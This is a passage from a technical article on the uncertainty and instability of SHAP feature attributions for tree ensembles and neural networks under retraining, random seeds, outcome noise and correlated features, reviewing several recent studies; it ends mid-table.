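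Slack and colleagues prove the equivalent result for BayesSHAP, where the uncertainty in a feature's estimated importance vanishes as the number of perturbations grows. Ketenci, Urteaga and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Shapley Network*, likewise object that both sets of intervals mainly cover random sampling error and miss the uncertainty in the model's outputs. TreeSHAP doesn't sample coalitions, so these intervals would have nothing to measure for a tree ensemble.

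When researchers do use a sampling method, its noise can account for a small or large part of the variation in SHAP values. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) tested this in *The Attribution Impossibility*, using breast-cancer data with 30 features (435 pairs). They called a pair unstable if the order of its two features flipped more than 10% of the time. When they ran KernelSHAP 20 times on one neural network, with 50 fresh background rows each time, 11% of the pairs were unstable. With 200 background rows, 4% were unstable, and across 20 retrained networks, 87% were.

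That dataset has only 569 rows. Hwang and colleagues, who used 100 background rows, generally found that changing the model's seed caused more disagreement than rerunning the explainer when the dataset had 392 or 988 rows, but less on two datasets of about 45,000 rows. This is plausibly because a large training set constrains the model more tightly but doesn't reduce the noise from using only 100 background rows.

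### How noise in the outcome reaches an attribution

A different training sample can change a SHAP value even if every other step stays the same. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2025) reconstructed a published workflow for finding biomarkers and refitted it on 20 resamples of its patients. Averaging the attributions over the refits gave a panel of 50 genes. The refit closest to this panel had 23 of the 50 genes, and no gene appeared in all 20 refits. The refits still disagreed when they were all evaluated on the same patients, so the choice of patients to explain was not the cause.

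Training samples differ in which cases they contain, and also in the outcomes of those cases. Two patients with identical test results may fare differently, and a leaf's value is an average of such outcomes. In the two-feature tree, the SHAP value of each feature at (1,1) is 0.375 times the value of the leaf there. Suppose this leaf averages 25 training rows whose outcomes have a standard deviation of 5, and hold the other leaves at zero. Then

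$$\mathrm{SE}(\text{leaf})=\frac{5}{\sqrt{25}}=1,\qquad \mathrm{SE}(\phi_1)=0.375\times 1=0.375$$

If the leaf's average is 10, TreeSHAP returns 3.75, with a rough 95% interval from 3.0 to 4.5. The SHAP value's error here is the leaf average's error scaled by a known factor, and TreeSHAP adds none of its own. With 100 rows in the leaf instead of 25, the standard error of the SHAP value would halve to 0.19.

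Real trees have noise in every leaf. If each of the four combinations of features has its own leaf, with value $w_{11}$, $w_{10}$ and so on, the SHAP value at (1,1) is

$$\phi_1=0.375\,w_{11}+0.125\,w_{10}-0.375\,w_{01}-0.125\,w_{00}$$

If the errors in all four leaves were independent, each with a standard error of 1, the standard error of $\phi_1$ would rise to 0.56. In a boosted model, the later trees fit the residuals of the earlier ones, so errors in different trees are not independent and no formula this simple applies.

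The calculation also assumes that the tree has the same splits in every training sample. Suppose the true average outcome is 10 at (1,1) and 0 elsewhere, but in one sample noise makes splitting on $x_2$ seem not to improve the fit, so the algorithm stops after splitting on $x_1$. The leaf for $x_1=1$ then predicts about 5. At (1,1), the SHAP value of $x_1$ falls from 3.75 to 2.5, and that of $x_2$ falls from 3.75 to zero, a drop ten times the standard error we just calculated. Across training samples, the values for $x_2$ may form two clusters, one at zero and one near 3.75, which a single standard error describes poorly.

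Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel (2025), in *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data*, face the same problem with their method RuleSHAP, which uses the branches of a random forest as terms in a Bayesian regression. Intervals for the regression coefficients are calculated as if the branches were fixed, although the forest selected them using the same noisy outcomes. Spadaccini and colleagues therefore fit a first forest to estimate each row's expected outcome and the typical size of the errors. They then draw artificial outcomes for every tree in a second forest and use the branches of that second forest in the regression. This lets outcome noise change the splits as well as the leaf values.

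### Random seeds and tuning choices

A seed determines the random choices in training, such as which rows and features each tree may use. Once the data are fixed, the trees of a random forest are independent draws, and the forest's SHAP value is the average of theirs. So if the values from single trees have a standard deviation of $s$ across seeds, the forest's value has a standard deviation of $s/\sqrt{T}$ with $T$ trees. If $s$ is 2, the forest's standard deviation is 0.2 with 100 trees and 0.1 with 400. Adding trees does not reduce the variation that comes from the training sample, because all the trees share that sample.

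Some models have no seed noise. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models with different seeds but without random sampling of rows or columns, and all 50 gave identical rankings. Testing such a model only by changing the seed will therefore make its rankings look perfectly stable. When they fixed the seed and trained each model on a different 80% of the rows, the rankings changed.

One seed often controls several things at once. In the main breast-cancer experiment by Caraker and colleagues, each seed also chose a new split into training and test rows, and 37% of the pairs were unstable. When all the models shared one split, 23% were unstable. They attribute the difference to the changing test rows, on which they computed the SHAP values. But a new split changes the training rows as well, so this comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from each.

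Tuning choices push SHAP values in a consistent direction instead of scattering them. Bensmail fitted 10,000 logistic regressions to tell tumours from normal tissue, using 100 strengths of regularisation (a penalty on large coefficients) on each of 100 splits of the data. The strongly and weakly regularised models differed in mean accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, but they ranked different genes highest. The gene HMGCS2 was among the top 50 in 73 of the 100 splits under strong regularisation and in none under weak regularisation. For CCK, the counts were 2 and 87. Bensmail also simulated 350 analysts who each averaged attributions over a range of strengths. The centre of that range mostly determined which single model an analyst's gene list most resembled.

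These were not tree models, and the effect might be smaller or larger for trees, but the mechanism applies to them too. If an analyst limits the small tree to one test, one of its two features gets a SHAP value of zero in every run.

Settings that the analyst fixes in advance are part of the training procedure, so changing them changes the training-procedure target. Refitting repeatedly with the same settings won't show this effect. If an automatic search sets them anew for each dataset, they vary with the data, and that variation is part of retraining variability.

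### Splitting the variance into parts

The law of total variance separates the contributions of data and seeds. If $D$ is the training dataset and the seed is the only other thing that changes, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(\phi\mid D)\bigr]+\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\phi\mid D]\bigr)$$

The first term is the variance between seeds on one dataset, averaged over datasets. The second is the variance between datasets, after averaging over seeds.

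Suppose there are two possible datasets and two possible seeds, and all four combinations are equally likely. The first dataset gives SHAP values of 2 and 4, and the second gives 6 and 8. The overall mean is 5, and the total variance is the average of the squared distances from it (9, 1, 1 and 9), which is also 5. Within each dataset, both values are 1 away from that dataset's mean, so seeds contribute a variance of 1. The two dataset means, 3 and 7, are each 2 away from 5, so data contribute a variance of 4. Someone who has only the first dataset and reruns the training with both seeds would see a standard deviation of 1, while the full standard deviation is about 2.2.

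If the four values are only a sample of the possible datasets and seeds, the estimate of the data variance needs a correction, because each dataset's average over a few seeds still contains seed noise. The correction subtracts the seed variance, divided by the number of seeds, from the variance of the dataset means. With the usual sample formulas, the same four numbers give estimates of 2 for seeds and $8-2/2=7$ for data. Two datasets are far too few for a reliable estimate.

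Applying the law a second time divides the data part. With $X$ for the feature values in the training set,

$$\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\phi\mid D]\bigr)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[\phi\mid D]\mid X)\bigr]+\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\phi\mid X]\bigr)$$

The first term on the right comes from outcome noise, and the second from which cases the sample contains. In the example with one noisy leaf, the outcome term is $0.375^2$, or about 0.14. All these terms measure scatter around the training-procedure target, not the distance between that target and the population target.

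Statisticians use the same law to split the uncertainty of a predicted outcome into aleatoric and epistemic parts. Aleatoric uncertainty is the noise in the outcome that remains however much data we collect on the same features. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or knowledge, so more data can reduce it. These names fit the parts described above badly, although UbiQTree, by Dubey and colleagues, applies them to attributions.

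In the formula, seed variance appears where aleatoric noise would for a prediction, but it does not come from noise in the outcome. It would remain even if the features determined every outcome exactly, and an analyst can average it away with more computing and no new data. Outcome noise enters through the data part, where its effect shrinks as the leaves fill with more rows. That effect on the SHAP value is therefore reducible, although the noise itself is aleatoric. The population target has no irreducible noise because it is the SHAP value of an average outcome.

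Spadaccini and colleagues use the labels in yet another way. They call the uncertainty that BayesSHAP measures "aleatoric" because the model is fixed, and reserve "epistemic" for the instability of the model's parameters. But aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to be irreducible, and BayesSHAP's intervals shrink to nothing with enough perturbations. Terms like "seed variance" and "outcome noise" are clearer than either label.

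### Attributing a model's uncertainty to its features

Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, study which features make a prediction uncertain, a separate question from how uncertain a SHAP value is. They keep the Shapley formula but change the value function from the expected prediction to the entropy of the predicted distribution, which measures how spread out that distribution is.

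Watson and colleagues give an example with two independent features, $X$ and $Z$, each uniform between 0 and 1. The outcome is normally distributed with mean $X$ and standard deviation $Z$. If a model has learned the true mean, ordinary SHAP gives $Z$ a value of zero in every row, although $Z$ alone determines the outcome's spread around its mean. Now suppose the payoff is entropy. The entropy of a normal distribution is the logarithm of its standard deviation plus a constant, and the average of $\ln Z$ is −1. Under the value function used in their experiments, $Z$ therefore receives $1+\ln z$ and $X$ receives zero. The value for $Z$ is 0.89 at $z=0.9$, where the outcome is more uncertain than average, and −1.30 at $z=0.1$. These attributions have no uncertainty themselves, because we know the distribution completely.

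For an ensemble that predicts probabilities, Watson and colleagues also separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two trees give a patient a 10% and a 90% risk. The average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, but each tree's prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The 0.47 bits count as aleatoric uncertainty, and the other 0.53, which come from the disagreement between the trees, count as epistemic. (Watson and colleagues note that other researchers dispute this additive split.) The Shapley formula can divide either part among the features. The results are again point estimates, and another training run could change them.

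*A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to forecasts with several outputs, such as the temperature at successive hours. A feature can then get credit for changing how the temperatures depend on one another, even if it doesn't change the uncertainty about each temperature on its own.

Ketenci and colleagues propose a neural network that gives each feature a Shapley value and a variance. These variances are easier to confuse with error bars, but they are part of the total variance of the prediction. If the outcome itself is noisy, that total stays above zero however much data the network is trained on, whereas the standard error of an average effect would shrink with more data.

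Watson and colleagues offer an interval with a guarantee. They train a model on half of the data, compute the Shapley values of the other half, and take the range that holds, say, the middle 90%. A new row's value will fall inside that range with at least 90% probability. The guarantee applies to new rows under the same trained model, so the interval measures spread across rows, as the width of a beeswarm plot does.

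## How much do SHAP rankings change when a model is retrained?

In the published tests on tree ensembles, retraining usually leaves a few strong features near the top of the SHAP ranking and reorders many of those below them. But the tests differ in what they change between models, and some bootstrap analyses may not refit the model at all.

### How to measure the change

The idea is to imitate another team that collects similar data and repeats the whole analysis. The analyst first fixes a background sample and a set of rows to explain, and keeps those rows out of training. Then come four steps, repeated perhaps 200 times:

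1. Draw a bootstrap sample of the training rows, or keep the rows and change only the seed.
2. Refit the model, including any tuning, feature selection or choice of model type that the original analysis based on the data.
3. Compute SHAP values for the same held-out rows with the same background data.
4. Store all the SHAP values, and each feature's rank by mean absolute SHAP.

The rows and the background stay fixed, so any difference between two runs comes from the models. This holds only for the interventional value function, because with the path-dependent one the background changes with every refit.

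The analyst can then summarise the stored results with rank intervals, top-*k* frequency and sign agreement. A rank interval usually runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of a feature's ranks. It describes how much the refits differ, and is not guaranteed to contain the feature's true rank 95% of the time. Top-*k* frequency is the share of refits in which a feature is among the first *k*. Sign agreement is calculated for a single row, such as one loan applicant. If loan duration lowers that applicant's score in 190 of 200 refits, the agreement is 95%. A ranking cannot show this, because mean absolute SHAP drops the signs. A feature could rank first in every refit and still raise an applicant's score in half of them and lower it in the other half.

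Percentiles summarize the variation between retrained models better than the full range does. In *Increasing transparency in machine learning through bootstrap simulation and shapely additive explanations*, Huang and Huang (2023) trained an XGBoost model of heart disease on 10,000 random splits of data from 918 patients. They reported the spread of each feature's gain, an older importance measure, but not of its SHAP values. Angina's share of the total gain ranged from 0.225 to 0.456, and they conclude that a feature can be twice as important in one training set as in another. But those are the lowest and highest of 10,000 results, and more runs can only widen the range. The middle 90% of results ran from 0.288 to 0.383 for angina and from 0.209 to 0.269 for cholesterol, the runner-up. Since these ranges don't overlap, angina must have ranked first in at least 90% of the runs.

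### Duplicates and overlapping samples

A bootstrap sample draws $n$ rows with replacement from a dataset of $n$ rows, so the chance that it misses a given row is $(1-1/n)^n$, which is about 37% unless $n$ is tiny. The sample therefore contains only about 63% of the distinct rows, and duplicates fill the remaining places. The refitted models are trained on fewer distinct cases than the original model was, which can make a weak feature harder to detect.

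The copies can also spoil the tuning. Suppose the analyst tunes each refit by five-fold cross-validation inside the bootstrap sample. A validation row has, on average, one other copy somewhere in the sample, and each copy has a four-in-five chance of being in the training folds. The chance that at least one copy is there is

$$1-e^{-0.8}\approx 0.55$$

So the model was already trained on more than half of the rows used to test it. It can do well on them by memorising, so tuning will tend to choose deeper trees or weaker regularisation than it would on the original data. The analyst can prevent this by putting all copies of a row in the same fold.

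Another option is to draw a subsample without replacement, which contains no copies. Cross-validation does something similar, since each of five folds trains on 80% of the rows. The drawback is that these training sets overlap heavily, so the models resemble one another more than models from separate samples would. For a plain average, the spread across subsamples that each contain a fraction $f$ of the rows is the true standard error multiplied by

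$$\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}$$

With 80% of the rows, this factor is one half. With 50% it is exactly one, but each model then trains on only half the data. SHAP values of a tree ensemble aren't plain averages, so the factor is only approximate for them. Still, rankings that look steady across cross-validation folds are probably less stable than they appear.

### What a bootstrap of the explained rows misses

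It is much faster to keep the trained model, resample the rows being explained, and recompute mean absolute SHAP each time, but this omits the variation from refitting. That variation can be large, as in the small tree from the earlier sections, where both bars are 2.5 long. The absolute SHAP values have a standard deviation of 1.25 across rows, so with 400 explained rows the standard error of each bar is about 0.06. But if noisy training outcomes give the leaf for (1,1) a standard error of 1, as before, refitting gives each bar a standard error of 0.25. The interval from the faster procedure is therefore about a quarter as wide as it should be. Explaining 40,000 rows would make that interval ten times narrower, but the standard error from refitting would stay at 0.25.

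Readers often cannot tell which procedure produced an interval. In *Intracardiac thrombus formations despite continuous oral anticoagulation in atrial fibrillation patients*, Ratajczak, Hohendanner and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of tree ensemble on data from 149 heart patients to predict blood clots, or their precursors, in the left atrium. They used 1,000 bootstrap resamples to put 95% intervals on mean absolute SHAP values. They do not say whether they refitted the models on each resample or only resampled patients for the finished models, and with so few patients the two methods could give very different intervals.

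They also compared SHAP rankings across five cross-validation folds, which does involve refitting. The top three or four features in each model were clearly separated from the rest, although their order varied a little. This is some evidence that the leading group is real, but it comes from only five refits, and any two of the five training sets share three quarters of their patients.

Salim and Ibrahim (2026) used two kinds of bootstrap in *A Machine Learning Approach for Predicting 30-Day Hospital Readmission*. For the AUC, they rescored one trained model's predictions on 1,000 resamples, so the narrow interval they report doesn't include variation from retraining. For the SHAP ranking, they retrained an XGBoost model on each of 100 bootstrap samples and recorded the top ten features each time.

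### Large and small datasets

Salim and Ibrahim report one of the more reassuring results. Several of the 55 predictors appeared in the top ten in all 100 refits. The leading predictors were plausible, such as earlier hospital visits, the number of diagnoses and the length of stay. The model had a modest cross-validated AUC of 0.664, so a model doesn't have to be accurate for its leading features to be stable.

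The ranking was probably stable mainly because the dataset was large, with 101,766 hospital stays, 11,357 of them followed by a readmission within 30 days. Even a bootstrap sample would contain about 7,200 distinct readmissions. However, top-ten membership is a lenient test, since a feature could fall from first place to tenth and still score 100%. Some patients also had several stays, and Salim and Ibrahim did not keep each patient's stays together when they split the data for cross-validation. If the bootstrap also drew stays instead of patients, it treated related records as independent and probably made the ranking look somewhat more stable than it is.

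A study of young athletes had far fewer cases to learn from. Saal, Teunissen and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropometrics, physical fitness, and sport-specific performance of young German canoe sprint athletes*, used test results from 729 canoeists to predict who would later compete internationally. Only 59 of them did, so a bootstrap sample contains about 37 distinct ones. Saal and colleagues refitted their XGBoost model on 200 bootstrap samples and ranked its 12 features each time:

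| Feature | Median rank | 95% rank interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 m canoe test | 1 | 1–2 |
| Bench press and bench pull | 2 | 1–6 |
| Endurance run | 5 | 2–11 |
| Sitting height | 6 | 2–11 |
| Age | 6 | 2–12 |
| Body height | 6 | 3–12 |
| 250 m canoe test | 7 | 2–12 |
| Ball throw | 7 | 3–12 |
| Sport discipline | 8 | 3–12 |
| 30 m sprint | 9 | 3–12 |
| Arm span | 10 | 4–12 |
| Body mass | 10 | 5–12 |

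The 2,000 m test is clearly a leading feature, and the strength tests are probably in the top half. The order of the other ten is very unclear, because their intervals all reach 11th or 12th place. Sitting height was among the three most influential features in the final model, but its median rank across the refits was sixth, and it could plausibly have ranked as high as second or as low as eleventh. Someone who saw only the bar chart might have started measuring sitting height in young canoeists. Saal and colleagues warn against reading much into features with wide intervals.

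Only part of this width comes from retraining. Each refit explained a new random selection of 30 of the 103 validation rows, and the SHAP values came from a sampling method instead of TreeSHAP. Both choices added noise that a better design would have removed. But Saal and colleagues do not mention repeating the tuning, and doing so would probably have widened the intervals. They allowed each tuning run up to 5,000 seconds, so 200 runs could have taken more than eleven days.

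An even smaller dataset shows how much a feature's rank can vary between refits. In *Explainable Machine Learning Models for Predicting Functional and Pain Recovery*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026; not the team behind the sepsis model) studied 88 patients recovering from hip fracture surgery. They ran five-fold cross-validation ten times, giving 50 refits, and applied TreeSHAP to the 17 or 18 patients left out of each. For recovery in daily activities, haemoglobin and age were among the top five features in at least 86% of the refits for both random forest and XGBoost.

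Platelet count was in the top five in 90% of the XGBoost refits but only 32% of the random forest refits. The forest figure is not much higher than the 24% expected if the 21 features were ranked at random. Yet platelet count is fifth in the forest's published ranking, which orders features by their average rank. Evidently, several features held fifth place in different refits.

These models also predicted poorly, with an AUC of about 0.60 for the forest and 0.62 for XGBoost, where 0.50 is no better than guessing. The high frequencies for haemoglobin and age show that refitted models kept using the same two features, but these frequencies are weak evidence about what helps patients recover.

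### New seeds, forests and neural networks

Random forests look very stable when only the seed changes. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis*, collected 5,396 matches from Europe's five leading leagues and trained models to predict the goal difference from counts of 17 kinds of event, such as passes and tackles. They trained each model with five seeds and compared the SHAP rankings using Spearman's rank correlation. For two rankings of $n$ features without ties, this is

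$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s two ranks. Identical rankings score 1, unrelated ones score about 0, and reversed ones score −1.

The forest's rankings had an average correlation of 0.990. Two rankings of 17 features have that correlation when they differ by four swaps between neighbours. A swap between first and second place lowers the correlation as much as one between 16th and 17th, so we can't tell from the average alone whether the top feature ever changed.

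The test was also easy for a forest, because averaging over many trees removes most of the noise from changing the seed. The seeds apparently didn't change the data split, since the XGBoost model had exactly the same test error with every seed. The 0.990 therefore measures only seed noise, not how much the ranking would change with a different sample of matches.

For a neural network, the average correlation was 0.909. Tsai and colleagues then used the same trained models to explain 17 matches played by a university team in Taiwan. The correlation between rankings was still 0.988 for the forest but fell to 0.231 for the network. This may be because networks that agree on familiar data can behave differently on data unlike anything in their training set. Tsai and colleagues instead suggest that the instability reflects university football itself, where no clear hierarchy of important events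 may have formed yet. That seems less likely, because the forest's ranking stayed stable on the same matches and neither model had trained on any university football. A stability figure for one set of explained rows may not hold for another.

Neural networks trained on different bootstrap samples can rank features differently even when there are very few of them. In *Bootstrapping-Based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Matijevic and Yau (2026) used six predictors to predict coronary heart disease in 4,434 participants of the Framingham Heart Study. They averaged the predictions of many networks, each trained on its own bootstrap sample. Diastolic and systolic blood pressure were the two most important features in one network, but ranked lower in others and at the bottom in some.

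Matijevic and Yau conclude that averaging networks makes predictions more stable but less interpretable, since each network uses the predictors differently. This only partly follows. The averaged model has its own SHAP values, which are averages of its members' values and so should vary less than those of any one network. The disagreement between networks is a bigger problem for someone who trains a single network and reports its ranking, because they can't tell from that ranking that another bootstrap sample could have put blood pressure last.

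They instead propose a single network, trained with a penalty for deviating from the bootstrap models' predictions. On the Framingham data, this reduced the average distance between the network's predictions and the bootstrap median from 0.088 to 0.057. They did not test whether the network's SHAP ranking changes when it is retrained on new samples.

### Why a correlation over the whole ranking can mislead

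Spearman rank correlation can overstate or understate how stable the top of a ranking is. Suppose two rankings of 47 features are identical except that each of the top five features has swapped places with the feature five places below it. The correlation is 0.986, although the two top-five lists have no feature in common. If two rankings instead match in the first ten places and have the other 37 features in random order, the correlation averages about 0.51, although a standard ten-feature chart would show the same features in the same order.

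Both patterns appear in a study of medical shipments with 47 features. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, trained six models on 5,964 shipments to predict whether each went by air rather than by truck or ship. They ran each model with 20 seeds and compared the SHAP rankings from all 190 pairs of that model's runs. Each seed also made a new split into training and test rows, and the SHAP values came from KernelSHAP with 100 explained shipments per run, so the comparisons mix the effects of retraining with other sources of noise.

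Jaccard similarity measures the overlap between two top-five lists by dividing the number of features found in both by the number found in at least one. Two lists that share four features score 4/6, or 0.67, and two that share three score 3/7, or 0.43. The average was 0.80 for gradient boosting and 0.76 for the random forest, so two runs typically shared four or five of their top five features. The baseline neural network averaged 0.38, which corresponds to two or three shared features.

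Over all 47 features, however, logistic regression had the most stable ranking, with an average correlation of 0.917, while the two tree ensembles averaged 0.76 to 0.79. Balfaqih and Arief explain that most features barely affect the tree ensembles, so small chance differences in training determine how those features are ordered. An analyst who looked only at the correlation would have underestimated how reliably the tree ensembles ranked the features that mattered most.

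Rank correlations between different types of model can overstate how well they agree about the most important features. Balfaqih and Arief averaged each model's importances over the 20 runs and compared the resulting rankings. The correlations were between 0.83 and 0.98, but the models agreed mostly about which features hardly matter. Their top-five lists had an average similarity of only 0.44, and one pair of models, with a similarity of 0.11, shared only one top-five feature.

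Averaging over 20 runs removes much of the noise from retraining, so most of this disagreement probably reflects real differences between the models. Logistic regression and the two smaller networks relied heavily on the destination country and the type of product. The tree ensembles and the largest network relied more on quantity, price, weight and value. Balfaqih and Arief also checked whether the models used the features SHAP ranked highest. When they replaced each of the top five features with its average, predicted probabilities changed by 18.3 percentage points, compared with 4.7 points for randomly chosen features.

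The models' accuracy ranged from 83.3% to 86.8%, with the tree ensembles at the top, which was a reason to prefer their explanations. But a team that had settled for logistic regression, at 84.3%, would have named different leading factors, and refitting that model a thousand times wouldn't have revealed the difference. If an analyst chose the model type by comparing accuracies, and the accuracies were close, each refit should repeat the comparison.

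The direction of the effects was much more stable than the rankings. For the random forest, Balfaqih and Arief averaged the SHAP value of each country's indicator over the shipments that went there. Going to Zambia lowered the predicted probability of air transport by 0.27 on average, and going to Nigeria raised it by 0.21. For the ten countries they discuss, the average effects were all at least 0.10 in magnitude, with a standard deviation across runs below 0.02, so they are very unlikely to change sign between runs. The SHAP value for a single shipment could vary more than these averages over many shipments.

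### Separating training from explanation

Hwang and colleagues used one seed for training and another for drawing the background data, so that they could separate the effect of training from that of a sampling-based explainer. In one comparison, they trained five models and explained the same rows with the explainer's settings fixed. In the other, they kept one model and drew five background samples. Each comparison gave ten pairs of explanations for every row.

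All five models were trained on the same rows, so the first comparison measures the effect of the training seed but not the variation that a new sample of people would add. This matters for the finding that the explainer caused more disagreement than the model on the larger datasets.

Hwang and colleagues also found that whether explanations look stable can depend on the measure of disagreement. They compared the disagreement between runs with a reference level from artificially randomised explanations. The disagreement almost never exceeded the reference when they measured it as the distance between two lists of SHAP values. But when they looked at which features were in the top three, it exceeded the reference in 10% to 65% of comparisons on a credit dataset of 45,000 people, depending on the model and on how they drew the background data. These percentages depend on the setup of the randomised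 explanations, so they are more useful for comparing measures than as absolute rates of failure.

The gap arises because small changes can reorder features with similar SHAP values. Suppose one run gives three features the values 0.30, 0.29 and 0.28, and the next gives them 0.28, 0.29 and 0.30. The distance between the two lists is only 0.03, but the order is reversed. On the credit data, even the top feature often changed. For one neural network, two runs with different random background samples ranked different features first 43% of the time. On two much smaller datasets, the feature that usually ranked first did so in 96% to 97% of runs.

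Confident predictions generally had more stable explanations. On the credit data, however, the explanations for several kinds of model varied more when the predicted probability was above 90% or below 10% than when it was near 50%. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the features' SHAP values were small and close together in these cases, so slight changes were enough to reorder them.

A reversal between two nearly tied features may not matter to someone who only wants to know roughly how much each contributes, but it matters a great deal if a lender has to list the three main reasons for refusing an applicant, or if a hospital keeps the top five tests and drops the sixth. Reporting the spread of the SHAP values next to the rank intervals helps readers judge whether a reversal matters for their purpose.

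## Why do correlated features make SHAP rankings unstable?

Suppose a dataset contains the same yes-or-no feature twice, in columns named $x_1$ and $x_2$. Each column equals 1 in half the rows, and the outcome averages 10 in those rows and 0 in the rest. A tree with a single split makes the same prediction for every row whichever column it uses, but its SHAP values depend on the column. When both columns equal 1, a tree that splits on $x_1$ gives $x_1$ a SHAP value of 5 and $x_2$ a value of 0, and a tree that splits on $x_2$ does the reverse.

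If training picks between the two columns at random with equal probability, each feature's SHAP value has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 2.5. More data reduces the noise in each leaf but not this spread, because the columns remain identical. Retraining won't reveal the instability if the software always breaks ties in favour of the leftmost column. Every refit then gives (5,0), and (0,5) appears only if someone reorders the columns.

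Real features are rarely exact copies, but near-copies cause a similar problem. Suppose the two columns agree in 98% of rows and the outcome depends only on $x_1$, with a standard deviation of 20 around the averages of 10 and 0. In a sample of 500 rows, the columns differ in about 10, and the tree can use only those 10 rows to tell which column predicts better. Say five of them have $x_1=1$ and five have $x_2=1$. The tree splits on $x_1$ if the first five have the higher average outcome. The expected gap is 10, but its standard error is $20\sqrt{2/5}\approx 12.6$, so the tree splits on $x_2$ in about 21% of samples. With 5,000 rows this falls to under 1%. But if the outcome depends equally on both columns, the expected gap is zero and the tree is equally likely to split on either column at any sample size.

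### The set of nearly equally good models

Statisticians had described this problem for other importance measures before anyone studied it for SHAP. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, look at every model in a class $\mathcal F$ whose expected loss (average prediction error) is within a small margin $\epsilon$ of a reference model's:

$$\mathcal R(\epsilon)=\bigl\{f\in\mathcal F:\ \mathbb E\,L(f)\le \mathbb E\,L(f_{\text{ref}})+\epsilon\bigr\}$$

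"All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful" (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2019) compares feature reliance across a Rashomon set, a group of models that predict almost equally well. For each feature, it finds the lowest and highest reliance of any model in the set. Reliance is the model's loss after the feature's values are scrambled across rows, divided by its loss before. A reliance of 1 means that scrambling makes no difference, and 2 means that it doubles the loss. When two features carry the same information, good models can rely on either, so both ranges are wide.

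In *Variable Importance Clouds*, Dong and Rudin (2019) keep each model's reliances together instead of reducing them to one range per feature. Plotting the reliance on one feature against the reliance on another shows whether they are substitutes. If they are, the cloud of models slopes downward, because models that use one feature more use the other less. Separate ranges hide this. In the example with identical columns, no good model gives both features a SHAP value of zero, but because each value can be 0 or 5, separate ranges might suggest that both features could be unimportant at once.

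A Rashomon set can include models that no training procedure would produce. For the identical columns, every model of the form

$$f(x)=10\,\bigl[a\,x_1+(1-a)\,x_2\bigr]$$

makes the same predictions, whatever the value of $a$. The SHAP values at (1,1) are $5a$ and $5(1-a)$. With $a=3$ they are 15 and −10, although hardly any sensible algorithm would choose that model. The range over a Rashomon set therefore answers a different question from an error bar. It covers what good models could do, without regard to how often training produces each of them.

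That can be the right question when the model is secret. Fisher and colleagues applied their method to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. They could not inspect the model, so they calculated how much any model could rely on race and sex while still predicting the scores well. They concluded that race, sex and proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors. This conclusion assumes that at least one of the models they considered relies on those features as much as COMPAS does.

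The Rashomon set also depends on the sample. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) reports that importance measures calculated over the set are unstable too, and combines them with bootstrapping to address this.

### How boosting might reinforce an early split

Each split in a tree can use only one of two near-identical features. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* that these choices often don't even out, even over the thousands of splits in a boosted model. Suppose the first tree happens to split on feature A instead of its near-copy B. This removes part of the signal that they share, so both become less useful to the next tree. According to Caraker and colleagues, A still fits the remaining errors slightly better than B, so later trees keep splitting on A and it ends up with most of the credit. They call this first-mover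 bias.

Their algebra supports this less than it seems to. They derive an advantage for A when the outcome depends only on A, but A has the same advantage before the first step, so the advantage doesn't come from going first.

If the outcome depends equally on two correlated features, boosting with linear regression steps should alternate between them instead of concentrating on one. Suppose A and B have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and the outcome is their average plus noise. Each boosting step is a regression on one feature, shrunk by a learning rate of 0.1. At the start, both features have a covariance of 0.95 with the outcome. After a step on A, the covariance with the remaining error is 0.855 for A and 0.8645 for B, so the next step uses B. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge this alternation. They attribute the concentration on one feature in real boosted trees to threshold splits,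 deeper trees and random sampling of columns.

The evidence for first-mover bias is mainly experimental. In one test, five equally relevant features had a correlation of 0.9 with one another. The leading feature's share of importance rose steadily as trees were added to a single model. The share stayed flat when the same total number of trees was divided among separately trained models and the results were averaged. This is fairly direct evidence that long sequences of trees concentrate credit.

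The effect seems moderate. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker and colleagues derive a formula for the ratio of the first mover's splits to those of another feature in its group. At a correlation of 0.9, the formula predicts a ratio of 5.3 if each split captures all of a feature's signal. They measured ratios between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth, with the lowest for trees three tests deep. For trees ten tests deep, the ratio was already 2.2 at a correlation of 0.3, so correlation explains little of the ratio at that depth.

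### Testing single models against averages

The main experiment on first-mover bias used simulated data with 5,000 rows and 50 features in ten groups of five. Features in the same group were correlated and contributed equally to the outcome, while the groups ranged from strong to irrelevant. Caraker and colleagues compared several ways of getting a SHAP ranking from XGBoost:

- **Single best** trains 30 models with different settings and explains the most accurate one, which is close to common practice.
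- **The large single model** is one boosted sequence of about 15,000 trees.
- **Seed averaging** trains 30 models with the same settings and different seeds, and averages their SHAP values.
- **DASH** (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP) trains 200 models with random settings and lets each tree see only 10% to 50% of the features. It keeps the models that predict nearly as well as the best one, picks up to 30 that use different features, and averages their SHAP values.

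They repeated each procedure 50 times on new data and measured stability as the average Spearman correlation between the resulting rankings.

| Method | Stability, uncorrelated features | Stability, correlation 0.9 | Prediction error, correlation 0.9 |
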